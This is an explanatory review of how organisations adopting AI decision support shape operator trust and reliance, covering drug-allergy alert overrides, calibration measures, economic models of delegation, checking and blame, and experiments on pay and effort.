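# Workflow redesign and operator trust in organisations that adopt AI decision support

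## What decision support is and what it means to trust it the right amount

AI decision support is software that recommends, scores or flags, while a person or a rule decides what to do. For example, a radiology program marks a suspicious patch on a scan, a risk model scores a call to a child-protection hotline, and an insurer's algorithm predicts how many days a patient will need in a nursing home. Staff who receive this output often ignore good advice and accept bad advice. Researchers in economics, computer science and human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have tried to find out why, and what an organisation can do about it besides improving the software.

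At a hospital in Birmingham, Alabama, the records software compares each drug order with the patient's allergy list. If it finds a match, it pauses the order and shows the doctor a warning. The doctor can agree with the warning or override it by picking a reason from a menu. The doctor is the *operator*, the person who receives the output at work and decides whether to act on it. The *recommendation* is to reconsider the drug, and an *override* is a decision that departs from the recommendation. The doctor also holds the *decision right*, the recognised power to settle the choice, because the software can pause the order but cannot block it. The software uses drug tables rather than machine learning, but a doctor who receives a warning from a learned model is in much the same position.

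Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, counted 101,492 drug allergy warnings in 2023. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of them, which looks more reasonable given what the warnings were about. In 70% of the warnings, the patient had already received the drug, and in 52% the patient had received it after the allergy was recorded. Fewer than one warning in ten concerned the exact drug on the allergy list, and the rest concerned a related drug. Masud and colleagues think the hospital could perhaps safely suppress more than half of the warnings.

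They also suggest that doctors may override warnings out of habit. Doctors at the hospital reported seeing the warnings coming and picking a meaningless reason to get past them. Prescribers overrode 98.5% of warnings about potentially life-threatening reactions, hardly less than the 98.9% for milder ones. Sound judgement and habit probably both contributed to these figures, but the override rate alone is not enough to tell them apart.

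### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, the extent to which an operator believes the system is dependable, while reliance is the behaviour of following its output. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, a review that researchers still use as a starting point, distinguished the two with a model from social psychology. In this model, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. They wrote that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". For example, an operator may trust a system and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on.

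Some of the reasons doctors select in override menus also have little to do with trust. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* reports that doctors overrode 59.6% of 1,243 firings of a warning about blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. The most common reason was that they would repeat the measurement. Some doctors did write that they disagreed with the recommendation, while others wrote that the decision belonged to another physician or that the alert disrupted their work.

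The reverse case, distrusting a system but following it anyway, matters more for an organisation because from outside it looks like successful adoption. Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news outlet STAT, described case managers at NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth. An algorithm predicted how long each patient would stay in rehabilitation. The case managers decided whether to press for more days or recommend that payment stop, and a physician reviewer made the final call. One case manager, an experienced clinician, was "instantly skeptical" of a 17-day estimate for a man in his eighties with heart failure, kidney disease and a broken shoulder. But the company's 2023 target was to keep total stays within 1% of the algorithm's projection, so ten patients projected to stay 100 days in total could stay at most 101. Former employees said they could be disciplined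 for missing the target. UnitedHealth said it was false that it used a tool to deny care or incentivised staff to do so, and that medical directors decide on Medicare's criteria. The account rests on internal documents and three former employees, so it shows how a person could follow a prediction without believing it, but not how often the target changed a decision.

Workers can feel pressure to follow an AI's recommendation even without a numerical target. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 workers in healthcare, finance and management, including a recruiting director who said the AI's recommendation had become the starting point: "If you disagree, you have to explain yourself to the team." Legal risk may add to the pressure. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reported research finding that such doctors could be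 more likely to lose a malpractice suit. In September 2026 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have given clinicians added protection when they override decision support, according to a clinician's commentary, Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). Clinicians in the state still have the right to disagree with it.

Workers can trust an algorithm without relying on it. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) presents an economic model in which workers override an algorithm too often because following it makes them look unskilled. A worker who always follows the software may find it hard to explain why the firm still needs them.

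We cannot conclude from a survey in which staff report high trust that they use the system well, or from a log full of acceptances that they trust it.

### Calibrated trust, over-reliance and under-reliance

Trust is *calibrated* when it matches the system's reliability, both overall and for each type of case. *Over-reliance* means following wrong advice, and *under-reliance* means rejecting correct advice.

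Parasuraman and Riley (1997), writing about automation in general, called over-reliance on a system *misuse* and neglect of it *disuse*. Lee and See illustrated misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. Their example of disuse was paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers. Parasuraman and Riley also used *abuse* to describe designers or managers automating a function without due regard for its effect on human performance. They argued that abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse, which implies that some operator errors originate with designers and managers.

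They also named false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and false alarms are more numerous when designers overlook how rare the danger is. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 prescriptions are dangerous, and that a detector catches 99 of those and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. It will raise 99 true alarms and 4,995 false ones. The detector classifies about 95% of all prescriptions correctly, but about 98% of its alarms are false. An operator who dismisses most of the alarms isn't irrational, but may dismiss some of the 99 true ones as well.

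Lee and See therefore argued that trust should be more than correct on average. They used *resolution* to mean how finely a person's trust tracks differences in the system's capability. Resolution is poor if trust changes little when capability changes a lot. They used *specificity* to mean whether a person trusts particular functions at particular moments or the system as a whole. In Birmingham, a prescriber with specific trust might treat a warning about the exact drug on the allergy list differently from one about a distantly related drug, but the override rates for the different kinds of match all lay between 98.7% and 99%.

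### A thousand cases

A correct average can hide mistakes in individual cases. For example, an AI system might advise on 1,000 cases, each with two possible answers, and be right in 900. Because there are only two answers, an operator who rejects right advice gets the case wrong, and one who rejects wrong advice gets it right.

Operator A accepts 95% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice. A therefore makes 855 correct decisions by accepting advice and 60 by rejecting it, or 915 in all. A accepts 855 + 40 = 895 pieces of advice, or 89.5%.

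Operator B also accepts 89.5% of the advice, but at random. On average, B accepts 805.5 pieces of right advice and rejects 10.5 pieces of wrong advice, making 816 correct decisions.

| | Share of advice accepted | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A | 89.5% | 45 | 40 | 915 |
| Operator B (average) | 89.5% | 94.5 | 89.5 | 816 |
| Accepting everything | 100% | 0 | 100 | 900 |

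A manager who looked only at acceptance rates would think A and B equally good. Both rates are also almost exactly equal to the system's true reliability of 90%, so both operators appear well calibrated, even though B would do better by accepting every recommendation.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, give this difference a formal basis. They define reliance as a rate, the probability that a person goes with the AI when the person's own answer differs from it:

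γ = Pr(final decision = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's own answer)

They then split the person's shortfall in two. *Reliance loss* comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and *discrimination loss* comes from following it in the wrong cases. Applying the split here requires assuming that operator and AI initially disagreed in all 1,000 cases and that the case files always hold enough information to tell good advice from bad. The best possible score is then 1,000. An ideal judge held to the operators' acceptance rate of 89.5% would accept 895 pieces of right advice and reject the other 105 pieces, five of them wrongly, for a score of 995. Reliance loss is therefore five cases for both operators, while discrimination loss is 80 cases for A and 179 for B. Telling either operator to trust the system more or less would address only the reliance loss.

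Real files are seldom so informative, which lowers the ceiling and means that some over-reliance is visible only in hindsight. If a good system gives wrong advice on a case that shows no sign of trouble, an operator who follows it has made no mistake in judgement, but the case still counts as wrong advice accepted.

Assuming only two possible answers also makes A's judgement look better. With more than two, an operator can reject bad advice and still choose a wrong answer. A loses 45 cases by rejecting right advice, so A must choose the right answer in at least 45 of the 60 cases (three-quarters) where A rejects bad advice to do as well as an operator who accepts all advice.

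Measuring any of this requires knowing what the operator thought before seeing the advice. If the operator already agreed with the system, accepting its advice doesn't show whether the advice had any influence. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that most collected a first answer, then showed the advice and allowed a revision. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, but Raees and Papangelis point out that this figure cannot distinguish appropriate from inappropriate reliance.

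*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) measured under-reliance and over-reliance separately among teams in a question-answering game. On average, teams failed to adopt correct AI advice in 3.9% of the chances they had to benefit from it, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. But the under-reliance rate rose to 64.5% when one of a team's two AI systems agreed with the team's wrong answer.

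These calculations require a right answer that someone can eventually know. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) object that researchers have applied the idea of calibrated trust to decisions that have no such answer, or whose goal is unsettled. The objection is persuasive for some of the systems above. An insurer can look up how long similar patients stayed in a nursing home, but how long a particular patient ought to stay is partly a judgement about what the insurer owes. Benk and Sokol accept that calibration suits well-defined problems. For other problems, a high rate of "correct" reliance may only mean that the operator and the designers judge answers by the same standard.

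### What an organisation can change

Besides improving the advice, an organisation can change the conditions under which operators use it. *Incentives* are the rewards and penalties for following or overriding the advice, including pay, targets, blame and legal exposure. NaviHealth's 1% target is an example.

*Role redesign* means changing who does which tasks, in what order and with what responsibility, because of the system. Mundane problems can make it necessary. In *It is there, and you need it*, Simkute, Luger and colleagues (2024) found scientists whose data was piling up unanalysed because they had to install the AI software themselves and could not use the command line.

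*Decision rights* determine whose choice prevails. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that, at one specialty hospital, mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings 54.2% and reminders 1.0%, though these alert levels also covered different kinds of error. The official right to decide, which economists call formal authority, can differ from effective control over the decision, which they call real authority.

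In *staged deployment*, the organisation introduces the system in steps and gives it more influence only after it meets a stated standard of evidence, called a gate. The first step may be shadow mode, in which the system runs on live cases but staff do not see its output.

The evidence on these measures comes from several kinds of source. Economic models show what a self-interested operator would do under stated assumptions, but not whether real operators do it. Experimenters can set the right answer in advance and count both kinds of error, but 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used lay participants and seven used a simulated AI. Field trials compare real staff with and without a system. In *Better Together?* (2025), giving child-protection workers a risk score improved outcomes for children. Override records cover far more decisions than any trial, but usually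 omit what would have happened if the operator had chosen differently. Interviews and case studies can uncover a motive, such as the fear of having to explain oneself, but not how common it is. Surveys reach more people but mostly capture self-reports. Staged rollouts follow operators over months, though the software, staff and caseload may also change in that time.

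## Economic models of who should decide and when checking pays

Several economic models show how a firm could install a better AI system and get worse decisions, even though everyone involved acts sensibly.

### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, modelled a boss and a subordinate choosing a project. At first neither knows which projects are good. Each can investigate, with a personal burden that rises with effort, and learns either everything or nothing. The boss's favourite project is worth B to the boss, and the subordinate's favourite is worth b to the subordinate. Their interests partly coincide, so on average the subordinate's favourite is worth αB to the boss and the boss's favourite is worth βb to the subordinate, where α and β are at most 1.

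A boss with formal authority picks the project they like best if their investigation succeeds. If they learn nothing, they should approve whatever the subordinate proposes, because its expected benefit to them, αB, is better than nothing and a blind choice could be disastrous. Aghion and Tirole call this rubber-stamping. It gives the subordinate real authority without the official right to decide, and it becomes more likely when the boss supervises too many people or the decision is urgent.

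Similarly, an operator who officially decides but has no time to look into the case can end up approving the AI's recommendation, so that real authority passes to the people who built the system and set its thresholds. UnitedHealth answered the reporting on NaviHealth by saying that medical directors make the decisions, which describes formal authority but leaves open who had real authority.

Giving the subordinate the decision right makes them investigate more, but the boss loses control over the choice. Let E be the probability that the boss is informed. If the boss can overrule the subordinate, the subordinate's findings matter only when the boss knows nothing, so the reward for finding something out is (1 − E)b. If the subordinate decides, the reward is (1 − βE)b, which is larger whenever β is below 1. Aghion and Tirole conclude that bosses should tend to delegate decisions that matter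 little to them or on which they can trust the subordinate, and keep those they already know a lot about.

This conclusion can fail if the subordinate knows of a comfortable option from the start. A restaurant inspector who is free to choose which premises to visit might pick the nearest ones, and would then investigate less after receiving the decision right. (A field trial with inspectors in Boston, described later, provides evidence on the value of such discretion.) Aghion and Tirole propose ruling out the comfortable option in advance, which requires the boss to know about it.

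Their basic model also assumes that the subordinate doesn't respond to money. When they add pay linked to profit, the subordinate investigates more and the boss has less reason to. The subordinate therefore gains real authority, even though the official rules stay the same. If the pay is high enough, the subordinate always recommends what the boss would have chosen.

### Why a firm might prefer a less reliable AI

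*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models a firm in which an AI investigates the options instead of the boss. At no cost, the AI finds the firm's best option with probability E and otherwise finds nothing. The firm first gives the final say to either the AI or the operator. The operator, who knows how reliable the AI is, then chooses how hard to work.

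The simplest case is one where the firm and the operator want the same thing. Say that success is worth 1 to the operator, that effort e gives the operator a probability e of finding the best option, and that this effort costs the operator e²/2. The operator's work is useful only if the AI finds nothing, which happens with probability 1 − E. A little more effort therefore brings a benefit of 1 − E and costs e, and the operator stops at e = 1 − E. The firm gets B if the AI succeeds, or if the AI fails and the operator succeeds:

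firm's payoff = EB + (1 − E)(1 − E)B

Without an AI, the operator works at full effort and the firm gets B. With an AI that succeeds half the time, the operator halves the effort, and the firm gets 0.5B + 0.25B = 0.75B. The payoff returns to B only when the AI is perfect. If the operator had kept working at full effort, the firm would have received B at any level of AI accuracy, so the entire loss comes from the operator's reduced effort. The operator is better off with the AI, because success minus the cost of effort rises from 0.5 to 0.625.

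Who has the final say also matters when the operator's interests differ from the firm's. The table applies the same formulas to an operator whose favourite option is worth 0.8B to the firm, and who gets half the usual reward from the firm's favourite.

| AI succeeds | Operator's effort if the AI decides | Firm's payoff | Operator's effort if the operator decides | Firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
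| Never (no AI) | 1.00 | 0.800B | 1.00 | 0.800B |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.700B | 0.75 | 0.725B |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.800B | 0.625 | 0.781B |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.908B | 0.55 | 0.845B |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.000B | 0.50 | 0.900B |

The firm should leave the final say with the operator if the AI succeeds half the time, because the operator works harder when the AI can't overrule the result. It should give the AI the final say if the AI succeeds at least 75% of the time. But the firm would be better off with no AI than with one that succeeds half the time, and it gains from having one only when the success rate is above 75%.

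When an AI has the final say but the operator's effort still matters, a firm might hold back the AI's reliability to keep the operator working. Athey and colleagues call this "unreliable AI". They also describe "antagonistic AI", which a firm biases towards options the operator dislikes so that the operator works harder to avoid them. In the cases they call replacement and augmentation, the firm wants the most reliable AI it can get.

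The result depends heavily on how operators respond. Athey and colleagues prove that the firm always gains from a better AI if the operator's interests differ enough from the firm's, or if effort falls slowly enough as the AI improves. The cost formula used above makes effort fall quickly, and it generously assumes that an operator without an AI always succeeds. The model also includes no other work for the operator. A firm that moved the saved time to other cases would recover some of that time's value, which is one reason to redesign the role when the software arrives. Dell'Acqua's experiment with recruiters, described in the next section, tests whether people put in less effort when they receive a better AI.

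In the basic model, everyone can also see when the AI has found nothing. Real systems usually produce an answer in every case, and some answers are wrong, so operators spend part of their effort checking them.

### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose that checking an AI output costs 10, that a check catches 80% of errors, and that an uncaught error costs the firm 1,000. Then

value of a check = error rate × 0.8 × loss from an uncaught error

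Suppose a check costs 10 and catches 80% of errors, each of which would cause a loss of 1,000. If the error rate is 5%, a check is worth 0.05 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 40 to the firm. But an operator who bears the cost of checking and only a fifth of the loss gains 0.05 × 0.8 × 200 = 8, so they skip it. If the error rate is 1%, a check is worth only 8 to the firm, so skipping it is the right decision for both.

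The firm wants checks whenever the error rate is above 1.25%, while the operator checks only above 6.25%. If the AI's error rate falls from 7% to 5%, it crosses the operator's threshold:

| AI's error rate | Value of a check to the firm | Value to the operator | Does the operator check? | Uncaught errors per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 56 | 11.2 | Yes | 14 |
| 5% | 40 | 8 | No | 50 |
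| 1% | 8 | 1.6 | No | 10 |

The better AI leads to more than three times as many uncaught errors, even though the operator knows the exact error rate and makes no mistake in judgement. Telling the operator how often the AI is wrong would therefore change nothing. At a 5% error rate, the firm could restore checking by making the operator bear more than a quarter of the loss, reducing the cost of a check to below 8, or paying the operator more than 2 per check.

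Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) analysed a more general version in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. Their worker can do the task by hand, hand it to the AI unchecked, or hand it over and check the result as closely as seems worthwhile. The institution cares more about success than the worker does. Huang and colleagues found that tiny differences in skill can move a worker abruptly from one way of working to another, and that a more capable AI can lower the quality of work from people who are poor at spotting its errors. The changes are abrupt because the worker's gain is proportional to the share of work handed over, so the worker does best by handing over everything or nothing. When they made each additional bit of delegation more burdensome than the last, the changes became gradual, but quality could still fall.

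Huang and colleagues illustrated the model with one clinician who read 38 cases with and without an AI. The clinician matched the experts on every finding in 17 cases without the AI and in 15 with it, while the AI by itself did so in 14. With the AI, the clinician's time per case fell by about a third. The difference of two cases could easily be chance, and Huang and colleagues don't present the exercise as a test.

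In their model, rewarding visible checks makes workers check more and narrows the range of skill levels at which AI lowers quality. This requires the firm to observe whether workers are really checking. For example, a reward for completing the menu of reasons would have gone to the Birmingham prescribers who picked a meaningless reason to get past an allergy warning.

Operators can often choose how long to check. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) treated checking as a search in which an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten minutes to repair once found, while a missed error takes up 600 minutes later. A sensible operator keeps looking until the chance that an error remains is too low to justify another minute. That threshold is 5 / (600 − 10), or about 0.85%, whether the AI started out wrong in 5% of cases or in 30%. A better AI therefore saves checking time without reducing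 the number of errors that get through, until its own error rate falls below 0.85% and checking stops. If the operator bears only a fifth of the 600 minutes, the threshold rises to 5 / (120 − 10), or about 4.5%.

Lijo also calculated the time lost to misplaced trust. An operator who thinks the AI errs a tenth as often as it does saves about 12 minutes per task, but the total loss is 33.5 minutes once someone has dealt with the additional errors. (These figures hold when the true error rate is above 8.5%.) An operator who overestimates the error rate tenfold loses only seven minutes. To justify not checking at all, a firm would have to audit 352 outputs and find no errors, which would make it 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%. This would be a demanding requirement for moving to the next stage of a deployment.

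The constant 0.85% depends on how the operator is assumed to search. If the operator stops at the first error found, slightly more errors get through as the AI improves. Lijo tested some of the predictions on an AI reviewer checking figures in company briefs. When Lijo told the reviewer that the drafts contained a tenth as many errors as they did, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures and missed errors in 22.5% of the briefs, up from none. However, the reviewer checked either everything or almost nothing, whereas the model predicts a gradual change. The experiment offers no direct evidence about people.

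The effort of checking AI output varies a lot from task to task. *The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that, because of this variation, the effort of checking limits the use of AI in regulated firms more than the number of errors does. Extracting a date from a contract takes longer than confirming it, so a tool can save time even if someone reviews every output. When a task is mostly judgement, checking takes nearly as long as deciding, so reviewing every output removes most of the benefit.

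### Unequal blame

Managers, courts and colleagues may blame an error more or less depending on whether the operator followed the system. Suppose that a case has two possible answers and that the operator thinks the AI's answer is wrong with probability p. Accepting the answer is then a mistake with probability p, and overriding it is a mistake with probability 1 − p. If a wrong acceptance brings 1 unit of blame and a wrong override brings 3, overriding is the safer choice when

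3(1 − p) < p, which means p > 3/4

If a wrong override brings three times as much blame as wrongly following the AI, an operator who wants to avoid blame overrides only when more than 75% sure that the AI is wrong. At exactly 75%, the two choices carry equal expected blame. The threshold would be 50% if both errors brought equal blame, and 90% if a wrong override brought nine times as much.

If an operator is 70% sure, with good reason, that the AI is wrong in each of 100 cases, accepting its advice would produce 70 errors and overriding it would produce 30. An operator who accepts because each acceptance is easy to defend causes 40 unnecessary errors. This operator's trust is already well calibrated, so the firm has to change how it assigns blame rather than provide more training about the AI's limits.

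Blame can also be unequal in the other direction. If a wrong acceptance brought three times the blame of a wrong override, the operator would override when only 25% sure that the AI was wrong. The workers in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* face a related pressure, as they override to show that they have skills of their own. An organisation would need to know which pressure its staff feel before trying to correct it.

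McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, built this kind of fear into a model of a judge who decides whether to release a defendant. Jailing someone who would have caused no trouble costs c₁, and releasing someone who reoffends or misses court costs c₂. Without a tool, the judge releases the defendant if the probability of trouble is at most c₁ / (c₁ + c₂). If a tool recommends jail and the judge releases the defendant anyway, the judge expects an additional personal loss, Δ, should the release go wrong. The highest risk at which the judge will release falls to

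c₁ / (c₁ + c₂ + Δ)

If both costs are 1 and Δ is 2, the threshold falls from 50% to 25%, so the judge has to be at least 75% sure that the recommendation is wrong before overriding it, as in the blame example.

A recommendation therefore improves decisions by giving the judge information, but it also makes decisions worse by making the judge more afraid of wrongly contradicting it. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that the second effect can outweigh the first, leaving the judge worse off than with no recommendation. For example, a judge who would be right in 80% of cases alone could end up little better than a tool that is right in 60% if the judge contradicts it only when certain.

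The fear may come from audits, lawsuits or bad publicity, which tend to punish one kind of error more than the other. Few people complain about an unnecessary medical test, and nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have behaved well outside. But the fear may also come from loss aversion, if people treat the recommended action as a baseline and feel losses relative to it more strongly than gains. Someone who feels such losses three times as strongly as gains would apply the 75% rule even with no manager watching, so a fairer blame policy would not entirely solve the problem.

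McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that the tool should give the more frightening recommendation less often, and make no recommendation in borderline cases. They show that a tool with this neutral output can be designed so that a judge using it does at least as well as either the judge or the tool alone. This works only if the neutral output puts no pressure on the judge. The problem would return if judges came to read it as a warning. They also assume that the judge understands how the tool produces its recommendations, and that the judge and the designer agree on how serious each mistake is. If the two disagree, pressure to follow the tool might improve decisions by the designer's standard.

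Penalising every override has a different effect from blaming operators after a mistake. Suppose an operator loses 1 from an error and 0.5 from the paperwork required for every override, correct or not. The operator again overrides only when more than 75% sure that the AI is wrong. But if the loss from paperwork exceeds 1, the operator accepts the AI's answer even when certain that it is wrong. Blame that falls only on wrong overrides never has this effect, because an operator who is certain that the AI is wrong expects no blame for overriding it.

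### Counting the same evidence twice

An operator with good incentives can still combine advice badly. When an operator and an AI examine the same blurry scan, the same shadow can mislead both. If the operator then treats the AI's agreement as independent confirmation, the operator counts the shadow twice. Economists call this *correlation neglect*. The quiz teams described earlier may have made the same mistake when they rejected correct advice because another AI agreed with their wrong answer.

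Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, worked out when this does harm. They express each side's evidence as a number that is positive if it favours one answer and negative if it favours the other, with a size that reflects its strength. Independent pieces of evidence can simply be added up. An operator who ignores the overlap decides by the sign of

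own evidence + β × AI's evidence

where β is the weight the operator gives the AI. Kong and colleagues call β trust, though it is closer to reliance. The *overlap*, λ, is the share of the AI's evidence that the operator already has. The AI lowers the operator's accuracy if λ is greater than 1 − β/2 and the AI's capability, measured by how informative its evidence is, is less than (β + 2λ − 2)/β times the operator's.

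For example, take an operator who is right 76% of the time alone, gives the AI full weight (β = 1) and already has 90% of the AI's evidence. By the formulas in the paper, an AI that is right 59% of the time lowers the operator's accuracy to 75.4%, and a better AI, right 65% of the time, lowers it to 75.1%. With the better AI, the operator counts more evidence twice and still gets little that is new. Further improvement in the AI raises the operator's accuracy, but the operator does better with the AI than alone only once the AI is right about 74% of the time. Above about 77%, the AI alone is more accurate than the operator using it.

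The harm in this example is less than one percentage point. It would be greater if the operator gave the AI too much weight. With β = 2, accuracy could fall to about 73%. Giving the AI too little weight offers some protection. With β = 0.5, an AI needs only 60% of the operator's capability to help, compared with 80% at full weight. But a strong AI then overtakes the pair sooner.

Kong and colleagues estimated these quantities from ChatBench, a 2025 dataset in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. The AI was either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, both 2024 models that newer ones have long surpassed. Across 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers, the workers' accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%. But they gave the AI's answers only 0.285 of the weight an ideal reasoner would have. With GPT-4o, workers were right 85.1%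 of the time, while GPT-4o alone was right 88.4%.

The overlap was small, about 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama. At the workers' low weight, double counting would do harm only if the overlap exceeded about 0.86. The data show that workers didn't ignore the overlap completely, but not how much of it they noticed. ChatBench therefore provides no example of a better AI making people less accurate. That remains possible in theory, and is more likely where the operator and software work from the same file.

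Under-reliance was the larger problem, but correcting it brought only modest gains. In a simulation, Kong and colleagues took the cases where worker and AI disagreed and replaced the worker's final choice with the answer more likely to be right, given the worker's confidence and the AI's accuracy on that question. With GPT-4o, this rule chose the AI's answer in about 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the real workers, and raised accuracy by 2.6 points to 87.7%. With Llama, it lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. Kong and colleagues think this is because the workers could read Llama's answer and judge its reasoning, while the rule used only the confidence and accuracy figures.

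The simulation is a limited guide to what calibration could achieve. The rule used the AI's measured success rate on each question, which a real operator would rarely know, so even the 2.6 points may be hard to obtain in practice. But the loss with Llama shows that the rule was cruder than the workers' own judgement, and a better-informed rule might have beaten them. Both results come from online workers answering test questions, and Kong and colleagues warn that their estimates may not carry over to fields such as medicine or hiring.

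In Kong and colleagues' model, if an operator ignores the overlap between their own information and the AI's, the pair becomes more accurate as that overlap shrinks, even if the AI gets no better. This suggests reducing the overlap as well as adjusting trust. Kong and colleagues propose training AI systems to supply what people miss. An organisation could also redesign the operator's role around evidence the software lacks, for example by having a nurse examine the patient instead of rereading the chart the AI has already processed.

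## Experiments on pay, blame and the effort people put into checking

The economic models assume that operators weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they personally gain from getting it right. Researchers have tested this by varying people's pay, the quality of the AI and the blame people face after a mistake.

### Paying people to work without the AI

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, argue that ordinary pay schemes encourage over-reliance. Suppose a worker earns γ for a right answer, loses β for a wrong one, and spends effort worth λ to work out an answer alone. Accepting the AI's answer takes no effort. If the AI is right with probability P_AI and the worker with probability P_H, the worker does best by accepting the AI's answer whenever

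P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

For example, if the reward and the penalty are both 10 and the effort of deciding alone is equivalent to 2, a worker who would be right 80% of the time alone should accept advice from any AI that is right at least 70% of the time. The worker may therefore be less accurate with the AI than without it.

Holstein and colleagues propose a bonus, θ, for each right answer that the worker reaches independently. The condition becomes

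P_AI ≥ P_H + (θP_H − λ)/(γ + β)

The distortion disappears when θ = λ/P_H, which is 2.5 in the example. A bonus of 5 would be too large, and the worker would reject advice from an AI that is right 85% of the time.

One experiment tested two bonuses on 180 online participants, who had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. The AI was an image classifier designed in 2017 and was right on about half of these photographs. Participants saw its answer and its confidence, then accepted the answer or moved to another screen to choose a category themselves. The baseline group earned 6p per right answer. The static-bonus group earned 3p per right answer, plus 3p if they had chosen the category themselves. The dynamic-bonus group also earned 3p per right answer, plus 6p for choosing the category themselves only when the AI's confidence was below 50%.

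| | Baseline | Static bonus | Dynamic bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer outright | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose for themselves but gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Accuracy on all photographs | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Photographs finished | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses sharply reduced outright acceptance. But many people on the static bonus went to the second screen and gave the AI's answer anyway, and some said they did so to collect the money. Others may have looked at the photograph and agreed with the AI, but the data don't show who did this and who copied. By a rough calculation, a rise in matching answers offset about three-quarters of the fall in outright acceptance. A manager who tracked only the accept button would greatly overestimate how much independent work the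 bonus produced.

The static bonus was probably too large. Holstein and colleagues set it assuming that solving a photograph takes 20 seconds, but people on this bonus took about 11 seconds per photograph while choosing most of the categories themselves.

The dynamic bonus seems to have directed effort better, because accuracy rose most on the photographs where people usually beat the AI. Holstein and colleagues report that the gains in accuracy are statistically significant, but this is doubtful. The overall gain of one percentage point is less than a tenth of the typical spread between participants, and with 60 people in each group it could easily be due to chance. Their test gave more weight to participants with more precise results, and it appears to have counted those weights as extra participants. The same problem affects the seven-point gain, but the change in how often people accepted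 the AI's answers is large enough to remain statistically significant despite it.

The dynamic bonus also slowed people down, and they reported more mental effort. Multiplying accuracy by photographs finished gives about 15.4 right answers per person with the dynamic bonus, compared with 16.3 in the baseline group and 17.0 with the static bonus. An employer with a queue to clear might do better without the dynamic bonus, even if it improves each decision.

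Participants were also fairly selective without any bonus. The baseline group accepted 73% of the AI's answers where the AI usually did better and 22% where people usually did better. The dynamic bonus lowered these figures to 52% and 13%, so it discouraged people from accepting good advice as well as bad.

### Paying people for right answers

Performance pay can also increase reliance on algorithmic advice. In *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues (2026) asked almost 1,500 people to estimate the prices of Airbnb apartments. Some received a fixed payment, while others competed in a tournament or earned more for better performance. Among those who saw an algorithm's advice, people on performance pay gave it about nine percentage points more weight than people on fixed pay.

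Performance pay did not make people's final estimates significantly more accurate, however. People on performance pay also spent longer on their own first estimates, before seeing any advice, but these didn't improve either. This recalls two experiments from 1986 and 1990 in which payment made people use an algorithm less. Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues suggest in *Incentives, Framing, and Trust in AI*, an earlier summary of their project, that payment in those experiments encouraged unproductive effort.

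Greiner's and Holstein's results are compatible. The price algorithm in Greiner's study was much more accurate than an unaided guess, so people who earned more for accuracy had good reason to follow it. Holstein's bonuses rewarded people for not clicking "accept", and they clicked it less.

### Whether a better AI makes people less careful

In 2022 Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested the prediction that people put in less effort when they have a better AI.

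In Dell'Acqua's model, a recruiter decides whether a candidate is good enough to interview. The recruiter uses an AI's score to work out the probability that the candidate is good, and can then either go with the more likely answer or investigate, which costs C and always reveals the truth. A right decision is worth 1, so investigating is worthwhile only if the AI leaves a chance of error greater than C. A more accurate AI leaves less doubt about most candidates, so the recruiter investigates fewer of them.

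If half the candidates are good and C is 0.1, Dell'Acqua's formulas give these results:

| AI's accuracy alone | Candidates the recruiter investigates | Wrong decisions per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 100% | 0 |
| 75% | 80% | 10 |
| 85% | 49% | 16 |
| 95% | 16% | 9 |
| 100% | 0% | 0 |

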